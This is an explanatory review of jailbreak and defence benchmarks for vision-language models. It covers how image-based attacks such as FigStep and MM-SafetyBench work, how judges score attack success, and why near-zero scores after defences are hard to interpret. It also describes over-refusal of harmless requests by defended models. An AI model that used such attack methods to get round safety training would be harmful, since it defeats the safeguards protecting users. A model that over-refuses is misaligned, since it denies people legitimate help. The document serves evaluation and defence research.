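# Measuring the safety of vision-language models when jailbreak and defence benchmarks saturate

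## How jailbreak and defence benchmarks for vision-language models work

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, a user can show it a chart and ask what it means. VLMs are also called VLLMs, LVLMs or MLLMs. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for hate speech or help with fraud. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model comply with a request that its safety training or filters should stop.

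Since late 2023, researchers have published collections of such inputs as benchmarks, which are fixed lists of test items that anyone can run on a model to count how often the jailbreaks succeed. Others have published defences, meaning anything added to a model to stop jailbreaks, and tested them on the same lists. Attacks succeed on most items against many undefended models, yet fairly simple defences bring the success rate on those items close to zero. Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, treat it as a puzzle that attack and defence are both so easy. Whether a success rate near zero means that a model is safe depends on what the lists contain and how the benchmark scores the model's answers.

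### From image to answer

Most of the VLMs in this literature have three parts. An image encoder, a network already trained on pictures, turns the image into a series of numerical vectors. A connector, often a single linear layer, maps those vectors into the space in which a language model represents words. The language model then takes the converted image and the user's text as input and generates the answer. *DRESS* (Chen, Sikka and colleagues, 2023), for example, joined a 1.3-billion-parameter encoder to Vicuna-13B, an open language model ten times that size, through a linear connector that started from random values.

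The language model in a VLM has usually gone through safety training on text before developers attach an image encoder, but the combined system often has not been safety-trained. An image can therefore introduce content through a route that the safety training never covered. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) give this explanation for the weakness they measured in *FigStep*.

Researchers disagree somewhat about where the damage arises. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) gave VLMs and their underlying language models the same harmful instructions without images. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely used open VLM, complied with 6.45% of the plain instructions, while its language model had complied with 3.28% before visual training. The figures for MiniGPT-v2 were 19.04% and zero. They attribute the increase to the fine-tuning that teaches a language model to answer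 questions about pictures, and they found harmful examples in the fine-tuning data. Retraining LLaVA without those examples closed only part of the gap.

Guo and colleagues blame the image itself. When they plotted a model's internal representations of safe and unsafe instructions, the two groups stayed largely apart with text alone, even after the visual fine-tuning, but mixed when an image was added. Both accounts can be true. Zong and colleagues used no images in that comparison, so their result cannot rule out a further effect of images, and a two-dimensional plot of representations is fairly weak evidence about what a model will do.

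### One item, from request to score

A benchmark item starts as a harmful request in plain words, such as a request for tips on how to bully a child, which appears in the workflow of *MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2025). *MMJ-Bench* takes 200 requests from HarmBench, an existing set of harmful text requests. An attack method then turns each request into a text-image pair. Some methods create a picture that conveys the content of the request, and others alter a picture's pixels by numerical optimisation. The model responds to the pair, with or without a defence in place, and a judge (a rule, a model or a person) decides whether the response counts as harmful.

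The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests in a test for which the judge rules that the model complied. For a test set D with |D| items,

ASR = (1/|D|) × Σ I(i),

where I(i) is 1 if the judge rules that the model complied on item i, and 0 otherwise. Lower is safer. When Weng and colleagues ran one image-based attack on LLaVA-1.5 with GPT-4 as the judge, the ASR was 0.84, or 168 of the 200 requests; a second judge put it at 0.505. Other authors report a safety rate, the share of harmful test inputs that a judge rules were handled safely, so that higher is safer. If the verdict can only be "safe" or "unsafe", the two figures add up to 100%.

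A response can count as "handled safely" without being a refusal. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) found that some models looked safe because they had misread the text in the image, or had described the picture when the question was about something else. It therefore added a refusal rate, the share of responses that begin by declining. A model that recognises danger should have a low attack success rate (ASR) and a high refusal rate, and none of the models evaluated had both. IDEFICS, an open VLM, had a low ASR because it produced text unrelated to the question, so even an ASR of zero doesn't show that a model recognised the danger.

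Later benchmark papers criticise the reliance on ASR more generally. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) grades each response on how harmful it is, how well it fits the intent of the request and how much detail it gives. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) also objects to one-dimensional metrics, and labels its items by risk scenario, severity of harm and how well the text and the image each hide the intent. However, the papers that produced the paradox mostly report ASR, which is only as reliable as the judge's verdicts.

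### Two ways of judging a response

The judge that takes less compute is a keyword rule. It searches the response for phrases typical of a refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot answer", and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Zong and colleagues used this kind of rule for their main results on text.

The alternative is a model-based judge, a language model that reads the response, usually along with the request, and returns a yes-or-no verdict or a grade. Llama Guard, which appears throughout this literature, is a version of Llama-2-7B that classifies content as safe or unsafe. Other authors give GPT-4 grading instructions or use a classifier that comes with HarmBench.

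A model-based judge can apply different criteria within one benchmark. MM-SafetyBench has 13 scenarios. In eight of them, including illegal activity, malware and fraud, a response is unsafe if it contains harmful content. In the two political scenarios, it is unsafe if the model expresses a political opinion. In the legal, financial and health scenarios, the model has to say that it is not qualified to give professional advice and warn about risk. A "successful attack" can therefore be instructions for writing malware or ordinary health advice without a disclaimer.

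With no image, LLaVA-1.5-7B failed on between 79% and 95% of the questions in the five political and professional scenarios, compared with about 5% for illegal activity. *The Safety Reminder* (2025), a paper on a defence, leaves out these five scenarios, which hold 708 of the 1,680 questions. It follows earlier work in reasoning that attacks on them rarely succeed, which is the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found. The most likely explanation is that the judges used different criteria. In any case, MM-SafetyBench scores from two papers may not come from the same test.

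### What the test items contain

Since every item joins a text to an image, and each of them can be safe or unsafe taken alone, there are four combinations:

- Safe text with a safe image. This is an ordinary request, and the model should answer it.
- Safe text with an unsafe image, such as a neutral question about a hateful meme.
- Unsafe text with a safe image, such as a request for help with a crime next to a holiday photograph.
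- Unsafe text with an unsafe image.

Guo and colleagues, who use this scheme, argue that a model should refuse every request except the ordinary one. They rank unsafe text with an unsafe image as the most harmful combination, and safe text with an unsafe image as the least. Because the scheme classifies text and image separately, it has no category for pairs that are safe individually but dangerous in combination.

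Four datasets carry most of the evidence on the paradox. The table gives their sizes and combinations as Guo and colleagues list them.

| Dataset | Items | Combinations, according to Guo and colleagues | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLSafe | 3,000 | unsafe text with safe image | photographs from MSCOCO, a public collection |
| FigStep | 500 | both unsafe | pictures of written text |
| MM-SafetyBench | 5,040 | safe text with unsafe image; both unsafe | computer-generated pictures, pictures of written text, and the two joined |
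| VLGuard | 1,558 | both safe; unsafe text with safe image; both unsafe | photographs, memes and advertisements from existing datasets |

Chen and colleagues made VLSafe for the safety training of DRESS. They describe 4,764 training items and 1,110 test items, and they set aside 3,000 of the training items for feedback annotation. That number matches the 3,000 in the table, so Guo and colleagues may have tested on items intended for training.

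FigStep has 500 questions, 50 on each of ten forbidden topics. GPT-4 wrote them and the researchers reviewed them by hand. Guo and colleagues count both the text and the images as unsafe, while Gong and colleagues call the text neutral and benign and place the harm in the image. Both descriptions are defensible, because the text is harmlessly worded but asks the model to do something harmful with the image. An item's place among the four combinations of safe or unsafe text and images therefore depends partly on interpretation.

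MM-SafetyBench has 5,040 items, which pair each of 1,680 questions with three images, one at a time. One image is generated by Stable Diffusion, one shows the question's key phrase as text, and one combines the two. The items are far from independent, because a model that refuses a question with one image may well refuse it with the other two. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and Liu and colleagues discarded those that GPT-4 itself answered precisely.

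The VLGuard test set, by Zong and colleagues, has 1,000 images. Each of the 558 safe images comes with one safe and one unsafe instruction, and each of the 442 unsafe images comes with one instruction, for a total of 1,558 items. A model should refuse 1,000 of these. The remaining 558, which pair a safe image with a safe instruction, test whether the model is still helpful. This can't be measured with any of the other three datasets.

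Researchers choose among these datasets by where the harmful content appears. *DAVSP* (2025), a paper on a defence against malicious images, uses MM-SafetyBench and FigStep but not VLGuard, on the ground that the harm in VLGuard is explicit.

A fifth collection, JailBreakV-28K, introduced in *JailBreakV* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), is much larger, with 28,000 items based on 2,000 harmful requests under 16 safety policies. In 20,000 items, the attack is in the text. To make these, Luo and colleagues generated 89,940 jailbreak prompts against eight language models, used Llama Guard to count how many of the models each prompt defeated, and kept the 5,000 most effective. They then paired each prompt with four images: a blank, random noise, a natural photograph and a generated picture on the prompt's topic. The other 8,000 items carry the attack in the image and follow the methods of FigStep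 and MM-SafetyBench, so a model that does well on those two benchmarks is already partly prepared for this one.

### Three common kinds of defence

Safety fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on harmful requests paired with refusals, along with some harmless requests paired with proper answers. VLGuard's training set has 2,000 images and about 3,000 instructions with responses. Zong and colleagues either mixed this data into a VLM's original training data or used it to train a finished model further. When they trained a finished model, they added a small amount of ordinary data because they expected training on VLGuard alone to make the model too cautious.

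A protective prompt adds an instruction to the input without changing the model. Liu and colleagues put a short text before each question, telling the model to refuse if what follows is unsafe and to explain why. This worked well on LLaVA-1.5 but less well on other models. They attributed the difference to those models' weaker ability to follow instructions.

Detectors are separate programs or models that check the input before it reaches the VLM, or the response before it reaches the user, and block what they classify as harmful. Guo and colleagues built one from a language model that receives only the written instruction, not the image. Jia and colleagues, who collected 15 defences, also describe methods that intervene in the VLM's computation while it generates a response. They note that external filters can slow a system down.

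Any of these can lead to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, which Guo and colleagues call over-prudence. Zong and colleagues illustrate it with two questions from XSTest, a text-only test. A model should refuse to explain how to shoot a person but should explain how to shoot a photo. A list that contains only harmful items doesn't measure over-refusal, so a program that answers "I'm sorry" to everything gets the best possible score, zero.

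### Saturation, and what a score leaves open

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to a limit, or to each other, that it no longer separates the systems tested. In jailbreak benchmarks, this means attack success rates near 100% against undefended models or near 0% against defended ones. In figures that Guo and colleagues reproduce from the original work on VLGuard, FigStep attacks succeeded against MiniGPT-v2 93.60% of the time before safety fine-tuning and 0.00% after it. If two defences score 0.00% on the same items, the benchmark cannot show which would hold up better on harder ones. Guo and colleagues expect the field to repeat a cycle in which a defence solves a new benchmark and another benchmark follows.

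An ASR of zero on a fixed list of prompts also doesn't show that attacks never succeed in real use. Statisticians use the word "estimand" for the exact quantity a score is meant to estimate. For these benchmarks, it might be the chance that a determined user gets usable help with fraud from a particular product within an hour of trying. But the test items are not a random sample of such users' attempts. Liu and colleagues kept questions that GPT-4 would not answer, and Luo and colleagues kept prompts that had already succeeded against other models. Inferring the estimand from the ASR therefore requires an argument beyond the score itself.

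A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and how many attempts are allowed. In the threat model Gong and colleagues give for FigStep, the attacker wants answers to forbidden questions, knows nothing of the model's internals, and has a single turn of conversation, with at most some control over settings such as the randomness of the output. A defence that stops this attacker may still fail against someone with fifty turns. It may also fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defence and so cannot come from a list of attacks published before that defence.

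The model may also pass by using a shortcut, a cue that predicts the correct answer without requiring the ability the test is meant to measure. Every image in FigStep is a picture of written text, so a model that refused all pictures of text would get a perfect score there but be useless for reading a menu. Visual leakage, where an item's text already reveals the danger the image was meant to carry, creates another shortcut. If the question next to a photograph of a knife mentions the planned stabbing, a model can refuse without using the photograph.

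One precaution against learned shortcuts is a held-out test set of items that the developers of the model or defence have not seen or tuned on. VLGuard has one in a narrow sense, since its training and test images are different. But both sets of images come from the same source collections, and GPT-4 wrote the instructions for both in the same way. A model fine-tuned on the training set could therefore score well on the test set by recognising the style of the instructions.

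## Benchmark comparisons in which both attacks and defences score near the limit

In a November 2024 paper, Guo and colleagues presented their own tests of undefended models alongside results that other researchers had published for defended ones. They knew of no earlier study of the paradox that attacks and defences both score near the limit, and theirs is the first full statement of it.

### Six models without a defence

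They tested six open VLMs on the four datasets described above. The table gives the ASRs in per cent. The VLGuard column covers only the 1,000 items that a model should refuse.

| Model | Release | VLGuard | VLSafe | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Dec 2023 | 88.60 | 58.28 | 65.6 | 86.87 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Dec 2023 | 81.70 | 58.47 | 53.2 | 83.29 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | Jan 2024 | 75.00 | 15.41 | 50.2 | 66.41 |
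| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B | May 2024 | 79.60 | 46.94 | 48.4 | 62.52 |
| InternVL2-8B | Jul 2024 | 74.60 | 25.41 | 45.8 | 60.20 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Aug 2024 | 69.80 | 49.46 | 32.2 | 68.61 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that all six models are at high risk. That is fair for VLGuard and MM-SafetyBench, where every model failed on about 60% of the items or more, but less clear for VLSafe and FigStep. On VLSafe, four of the six models complied with fewer than half of the requests. On FigStep, the ASR fell by half between the oldest and newest models, with no added defence. So attack success rates were not uniformly close to 100%, even in the paper that made the paradox known.

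The MM-SafetyBench scores of the four newer models also depend on the kind of image. LLaVA-1.5-7B failed about 87% of the time with each of the three kinds, but Qwen2-VL failed on 81.07% of the items with a generated picture and 60.36% of those with a picture of text. The other three newer models show a similar gap. Perhaps a model is more likely to recognise the danger when it reads the dangerous phrase. Or generated pictures may often fail to convey the request, so that the model gives a harmless answer which the judge counts as a successful attack.

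Guo and colleagues add that a VLM can produce harmful text when a user only asks it to describe a picture. They show two Qwen2-VL captions as evidence but don't report how often this happens. One caption describes a meme about the history of slavery but includes the objection that the meme misrepresents that history, so it is a doubtful example of harm.

### The same benchmarks with a defence

For the defence half of the paradox, Guo and colleagues reproduced figures from two papers. Zong and colleagues used safety fine-tuning in their work on VLGuard. In *AdaShield*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) put a protective prompt before the user's input, and the version that Guo and colleagues cite refines the prompt's wording over several rounds.

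| Defence | Model | FigStep, before and after | Second test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety fine-tuning | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90.40 → 0.00 | 72.62 → 0.90 |
| Safety fine-tuning | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 92.90 → 0.00 | 55.88 → 0.90 |
| Safety fine-tuning | MiniGPT-v2 | 93.60 → 0.00 | 87.33 → 10.18 |
| Protective prompt | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 70.47 → 10.47 | 75.75 → 15.22 |
| Protective prompt | CogVLM | 85.19 → 0.00 | 83.62 → 1.37 |
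| Protective prompt | MiniGPT-v2-13B | 95.71 → 0.00 | 65.75 → 0.00 |

The second test is VLGuard's unsafe images for the fine-tuned models and MM-SafetyBench for the models with a protective prompt.

These results required little safety data or training time. The fine-tuning runs shown here mixed safety data into the training data, and it made up 0.3% of the total for LLaVA-1.5. Training the finished 7B model further took less than an hour on two A100 GPUs and also reduced the FigStep attack's success rate to zero.

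Not every figure is near zero, though. LLaVA-1.5-13B still failed on about one FigStep item in ten with the protective prompt. The fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 0.00% on FigStep, but it complied with 10.58% of a set of harmful requests without images when Zong and colleagues added a simple text jailbreak. That is far below the original model's 78.27%, but readers could not infer the remaining failures from the FigStep score.

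### Incompatible scores for the same model

Three tables in Guo and colleagues' paper give different ASRs on FigStep for LLaVA-1.5-13B without a defence: 53.2%, 70.47% and 92.90%. The first figure comes from their own test, and the other two are the starting points in the table above. The lowest and highest differ by almost 40 percentage points.

Zong and colleagues' 92.90% attack success rate and the 70.47% in *AdaShield* both rest on keyword rules, so the 22-point gap can't come from one paper using a keyword rule and the other a model-based judge, although their lists of phrases may have differed. Zong and colleagues used FigStep's 500 questions, always took the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), and stopped each response after 256 tokens. When they scored the responses with Llama Guard instead, the rate was 88.14%, less than five points lower.

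With 500 items and a yes-or-no verdict on each, every ASR must be a multiple of 0.2%. The 53.2% figure corresponds to 266 successes, but 70.47% is not a multiple of 0.2%, so it must come from a different number of items or from some kind of averaging. The 92.90% figure would require 464.5 successes, so Zong and colleagues either left some items out, processed the results in another way, or misprinted the figure.

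Guo and colleagues describe both keyword rules and Llama Guard but do not say which produced the 53.2% figure, so the cause of the largest gap remains unknown.

Reported results differ on VLGuard as well as on FigStep. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on unsafe instructions paired with safe images, Guo and colleagues report 87.46%, the same figure as Zong and colleagues. On unsafe images, Guo and colleagues report 90.05%, while Zong and colleagues report 72.62%. For the 13B model, the figures on unsafe images are 87.10% and 55.88% respectively. A general difference in set-up would be unlikely to change the 7B model's result by 17 points on one subset and leave it identical to two decimal places on the other.

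Two later benchmarks widen the range further. The next table collects the scores of undefended LLaVA-1.5 models under the FigStep attack.

| Reported by | Model | ASR (%) | Requests | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90.40 / 88.80 | FigStep's own | keyword rule / Llama Guard |
| Zong and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 92.90 / 88.14 | FigStep's own | keyword rule / Llama Guard |
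| Wang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 70.47 | FigStep | keyword rule |
| Guo and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 65.6 | FigStep's own | not stated |
| Guo and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 53.2 | FigStep's own | not stated |
| Weng and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84 / 50.5 | 200 from HarmBench | GPT-4 / HarmBench classifier |
| Jia and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | 15.47 | newly generated | grades for harm, fit and detail |

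Zong et al., Weng et al. and Jia et al. each fine-tuned the model on VLGuard and then measured an attack success rate (ASR) of zero. The measured improvement from the same defence can therefore be 90, 50 or 15 points. Most of that variation comes from the starting ASR, so the size of a drop is a poor measure of how good a defence is. Readers can interpret the drop only if the researchers ran the model with and without the defence on the same items, and reported the judge, the number of items and the generation settings.

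### Do images weaken the safeguards?

Guo and colleagues attribute the models' vulnerability to attack to the image input itself. They reject the rival explanation that fine-tuning on images undoes the language model's safety training.

Part of their evidence is the plot in which representations of safe and unsafe instructions mix once an image is added. They made it with three LLaVA models and their underlying language models. VLGuard suited the comparison because it pairs the same safe images with both kinds of instruction.

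However, the mixing in the plot may be partly a product of averaging. Guo and colleagues got each input's point by averaging the model's internal vectors over the text and the image together. An image usually contributes far more vectors than a dozen-word instruction, so two inputs that share an image will have close averages even if the model processes their instructions differently.

They also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the model's computation. With safe instructions, LLaVA put more weight on harmful images than on safe ones. When they kept the image but replaced the safe instruction with an unsafe one, the weights hardly changed. From this, they infer that the image's harmful content draws the attention and raises the risk of a harmful response.

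This is suggestive at best. VLGuard's harmful images include many memes and advertisements, which may attract attention because they contain writing. A model also has to attend to a dangerous image to refuse it, so more attention doesn't by itself explain a failure to refuse.

*Eyes Closed, Safety on* (2024), an earlier paper on a defence, also reports that image features let requests bypass the language model's safety mechanisms, although the model can still identify its own response as unsafe.

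Two experiments by Zong and colleagues are more informative because they changed the training and then measured the responses. In one, they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on text-only safety data. The model then refused every plain harmful request without an image, but the attack success rate on FigStep fell only from 90.40% to 87.00%. Safety training in text did not carry over to images, as Guo and colleagues would predict.

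The other experiment, retraining LLaVA without the 247 examples that Llama Guard had flagged as unsafe, favours the fine-tuning account. With Llama Guard as the judge, the ASR on FigStep fell from 88.80% to 72.60% for the 7B model and from 88.14% to 73.28% for the 13B model. Every FigStep item includes an image both before and after retraining, so images cannot explain the drop. Most of the weakness remained, and Guo and colleagues may well be right that images are the main route, but their claim that images are the cause *rather than* fine-tuning is too strong.

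### Attacks and defences under one protocol

If the paradox came only from comparing incompatible papers, it should disappear when one team runs all the tests. In MMJ-Bench, Weng and colleagues tested six attacks and four defences on six open models, running one attack at three strengths for a total of eight attack settings.

The attacks no longer score near the limit. Averaged over the models, the attack success rate (ASR) of each attack setting lies between 39.1% and 54.1% with GPT-4 as the judge, and between 22.2% and 42.1% with the HarmBench classifier. Every model had an ASR above 55% for at least one attack when GPT-4 was the judge. But an attack that worked well on one model often did poorly on another. FigStep, for example, reached 85.5% against Qwen-VL and 19.5% against the smaller MiniGPT-4.

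The near-zero scores reported for defences hold up for some models and defences but not others. Fine-tuning on VLGuard reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of both LLaVA models to zero in all eight settings, as judged by the HarmBench classifier. The same training helped Qwen-VL much less, lowering its ASR from 42% to 33% on FigStep and from 27% to 25% on the MM-SafetyBench attack. The near-zero scores may therefore depend partly on the LLaVA family, which much of this research uses. AdaShield did reduce Qwen-VL's ASR to zero on FigStep, but Weng and colleagues tested it only on the three attacks of the type it was built for. JailGuard, a detector that compares a model's responses to altered copies of the input, lowered LLaVA-1.5's ASR on FigStep only from 50.5% to 38.5%.

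MMJ-Bench has 200 requests, but the published scores for AdaShield are all consistent with a total of 175 requests, and those for CIDER, which detects images with manipulated pixels, are consistent with a total of 160. Weng and colleagues may have set some requests aside to tune these defences. That would be reasonable, but the rows of their table would then not cover exactly the same requests.

Jia and colleagues made a larger comparison in OmniSafeBench-MM, with 13 attacks and 15 defences. They also define success more strictly. A response must score at least 3 out of 10 for harm and at least 3 out of 5 each for fit with the request and detail, so a vague harmful answer counts as a failed attack. They mention 18 models in the abstract, but the main results cover ten, five of them commercial.

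Under this rule, attack success rates (ASRs) vary widely across the models of 2025. FigStep succeeded 4.20% of the time against both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, 24.33% against Doubao-Seed, another commercial model, and 51.27% against GLM-4.1V, an open one. MML, a newer attack, reached 15.27% against GPT-5 and 52.20% against Qwen3-VL-Plus. A model that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to another. DeepSeek-VL2's ASR was 0.33% for MML but 44.53% for FigStep.

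Thirteen of the defences work outside the model, and Jia and colleagues tested them all on GPT-4o against four attacks. Without a defence, FigStep succeeded only 9.67% of the time, which left little room for a defence to show an improvement. MML succeeded 56.60% of the time without a defence. Two defences brought it below 1%, but six left it above 55%. QGuard was one of the two that worked against MML, but it only reduced the success rate of a third attack, CS-DJ, from 23.00% to 18.67%. None of the 13 defences brought all four attacks below 10%. Testing QGuard on only MML or only CS-DJ would therefore give a misleading picture of how well it works.

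Without any defence, LLaVA-1.5 looks far safer here than GPT-4o. CS-DJ never succeeded against it and MML succeeded 0.67% of the time, even though it followed 87% of VLGuard's unsafe instructions. It probably can't follow such complicated inputs, or can't give answers detailed enough to count as successful attacks. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the answers of MiniGPT-4, another weak model, might lack detail because of remaining safety training or because of limited ability.

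They also report that fine-tuning on VLGuard made LLaVA-1.5 slightly more vulnerable to MML, and warn that strengthening a model against one threat can weaken it against another. The warning is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. The attack success rate rises from 0.67% to 1.13% in their table but from 0.93% to 1.73% in their text, and by either set of figures the attack hardly worked before fine-tuning.

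Attacks and defences both still score near the limit in 2026. A paper from August 2026 reports an attack success rate of about 80% on MM-SafetyBench against large commercial models. Saturation also occurs outside jailbreak tests. Akhtar and colleagues (2026) applied a saturation index to 60 benchmarks and found 29 of them highly saturated.

### Four readings of a score near zero

A defended model's score of 0.00% on FigStep may reflect real progress, and there is some evidence that it does. Zong and colleagues asked three people to compare responses from before and after fine-tuning without telling them which was which. For the LLaVA models, the evaluators preferred the fine-tuned version on at least 90% of the unsafe items and had no clear preference on the harmless ones. The sample was small, with 30 items from each of VLGuard's three subsets. Zong and colleagues also removed all privacy-related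 examples from a reduced training set, and the model still refused every privacy-related item among VLGuard's unsafe images, so its refusals apparently generalised beyond the topics in its training data.

A second possibility is tuning to the benchmark. A defence can fit a type of attack without being trained on the test items, and the VLGuard training set does not consist of FigStep's pictures of text. AdaShield is the clearest case, because its designers aimed it at attacks that place harmful content in the image. With GPT-4o, Jia and colleagues found that a simpler version of it reduced FigStep's success rate to 1.27% but left MML's at 37.93%. That defence is useful to someone who expects only attacks like FigStep, but its FigStep score is close to irrelevant to a general claim about safety.

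A defence may also score near the limit because the model refuses nearly everything. Guo and colleagues favour this explanation because they found that defended models often declined to describe harmless pictures. The defence may still have brought real progress, since a model can become better at recognising harmful inputs while also refusing more harmless ones.

Finally, the measurement may be faulty. Guo and colleagues got ASRs close to zero on FigStep by telling models to answer the question and then add an apology, which a keyword rule counts as a refusal. A model's misunderstanding of the task can also lower the score, as it did on MM-SafetyBench. Weng and colleagues found that MiniGPT-4 mistook FigStep's prompt for a request to draw something and apologised that it could not generate images. A judge would correctly call this response harmless, but the protection would disappear once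 the model understood the task.

These interpretations can all be partly true of one model, and anyone deciding whether to release it needs to know how far each applies. A table of attack success rates (ASRs) can't show this, even if it covers many attacks and defences, because each entry records only how often a judge counted an attack as successful. The table can rule out some claims, as the Qwen-VL results rule out the claim that fine-tuning on VLGuard makes any VLM safe. To support a positive claim, researchers also need to test the model on harmless requests in the same form as the jailbreaks and check that it understands the harmful ones. MMJ-Bench partly addresses this by reporting scores on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, alongside the ASRs. But MM-Vet's questions are ordinary, so a model can score well on them while refusing every image of a numbered list.

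## What statistics and measurement theory allow one to infer from a score near zero

A score of 0.00% on FigStep means that the judge counted no response as a successful attack in one test run. Calling the model safe, or safer than a model that scored 5%, is a claim about inputs that nobody has tested. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine when attack success rates (ASRs) can support such claims. They discuss text-only jailbreaks, but their argument does not depend on the inputs being text-only.

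### What the score estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial is an estimate for future patients. The estimand behind it depends on three choices:

- the success criteria s, which define the responses that count as harmful;
- the goal distribution D, the population of harmful requests that the test requests represent;
- the conditions C, which cover the attacker's knowledge, resources and constraints.

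With one attempt per request, the estimand is

α = P[s(R, Q) = 1],

where Q is a random request from D and R is the model's response to it under the conditions C. A benchmark replaces s with a judge and D with a list of items.

Zong and colleagues used a keyword rule as a proxy for the success criteria in their FigStep tests. The conditions were one response per item, generated by choosing the most probable next token at every step. The goal distribution is much harder to state, because it is unclear what population of real requests FigStep's questions represent.

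On this account, two ASRs can be compared if they meet two conditions. Conceptual coherence requires their estimands to be worth comparing. A trial that compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one would fail this condition, however many patients took part. Measurement validity requires each ASR to estimate its estimand accurately. Confidence intervals account only for chance variation, so they can't correct a failure of either condition. The conflicting FigStep scores for undefended LLaVA-1.5-13B probably fail at least one condition.

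A score can be invalid because the requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues, in which models complied with 31% to 52% of the requests without any attack. One request asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests on political activities, one asks for something that clearly violates the OpenAI policy behind the category, seven are borderline and two are plainly acceptable. A model would have to refuse harmless questions to score zero on a list like this, so a zero would be a bad sign. A comparison between models is also invalid if the judge errs more often on one model's responses than on another's.

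They also object to comparisons between categories of risk, because nobody has matched the requests for difficulty. On MM-SafetyBench, a higher ASR for fraud than for malware might only mean that the fraud questions were milder.

### One attempt against the best of 392

Their main example of incoherent estimands is a 2023 paper in which Huang and colleagues compared their own attack with an earlier one, GCG, on the text model Llama 2 13B Chat. The paper reported attack success rates of 0.89 for the new attack and 0.31 for GCG. Huang and colleagues generated one response per request for GCG but 392 for their own attack (eight under each of 49 sampling settings), from which a scoring model chose one for the judge. The 0.89 is therefore close to the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses was harmful.

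If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 1% and N = 392, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. A model that refuses a request 99 times out of 100 will therefore almost certainly pass on that request in the GCG test and almost certainly fail in the test that allows 392 attempts. The two ASRs might differ by this much even if the attacks were equally good. A fair comparison would allow GCG 392 attempts as well.

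Chouldechova and colleagues then measured the effect of repeating the same attack. They took the 100 requests from the original paper and generated 49 responses to each under every sampling setting. On the 13B model, the ASR for a single attempt stayed at about 0.2 under nearly all settings, while the ASR for the best of 49 rose as the sampling became more random. It rose because fewer requests had a practically zero chance of success, even though many became less likely to succeed on a given attempt. If 20 requests out of 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do, the ASR stays at 20% however often the attack is repeated. If all 100 succeed a fifth of the time, the ASR for a single attempt is also 20%, but practically all of them will succeed at least once in 49 attempts.

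In another experiment they used the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues, unaltered, on Llama 2 7B Chat. With 50 responses per request and a temperature of 2.0, which makes responses very random, the ASR reached 0.83. Chu and colleagues had reported 0.88 for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on this model, also with about 50 attempts, and less than 0.6 for most of the others. The judges differed, so the comparison is rough. Still, anyone who claims that an attack works because it succeeds within 50 attempts should show that it beats 50 repetitions of the unaltered request.

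The 0.83 probably overstates the danger. These are the same 160 requests that include the question about dating apps, and a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses will flag at least one in a set of 50 about 39% of the time. Many products also don't let users raise the temperature to 2.0. But the experiment does show that an ASR, whether low or high, can't be interpreted without the number of attempts.

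### No successes in 500 items

Suppose a defended model is tested once on each of 500 independent items, and no attack succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^500, which is 5% at p = 0.6%. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore 0.6%, because any higher rate would produce at least one success in more than 95% of such tests. The true rate may well be far lower, but 500 items are too few to establish that.

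The usual formula for error bars fails when the observed score is zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a yes-or-no score as √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the observed score and n is the number of items. When s = 0, the standard error is zero whether n is ten or ten thousand. The formula relies on a large-sample approximation, which doesn't hold when there are no successes. Only 16% of 445 articles on benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to a review cited in *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026).

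An upper bound of 0.6% does not rule out frequent success when an attacker can make repeated attempts. If every item had that rate, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once on a given item about 45% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for tests of other sizes, also with no successes.

| Independent items | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
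|---|---|---|
| 200 (as in MMJ-Bench) | 1.49% | 78% |
| 500 (FigStep) | 0.60% | 45% |
| 1,000 (VLGuard's unsafe items) | 0.30% | 26% |
| 1,680 (MM-SafetyBench's questions) | 0.18% | 16% |
| 5,040 (MM-SafetyBench's items) | 0.06% | 6% |

The last column assumes that attempts are independent and that all items have the same success rate. In practice, rates differ because some requests are more blatant than others, safety training covers some topics better, and a model may read one picture correctly and misread the next. If attempts always succeeded on 0.6% of items and never on the rest, 100 attempts per item would still succeed on only 0.6% of them. For a given average rate, the share of items on which at least one attempt succeeds is highest when all items have the same rate, so 45% is an upper limit. The true figure could be anywhere below that, and one response per item is not enough to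 estimate it.

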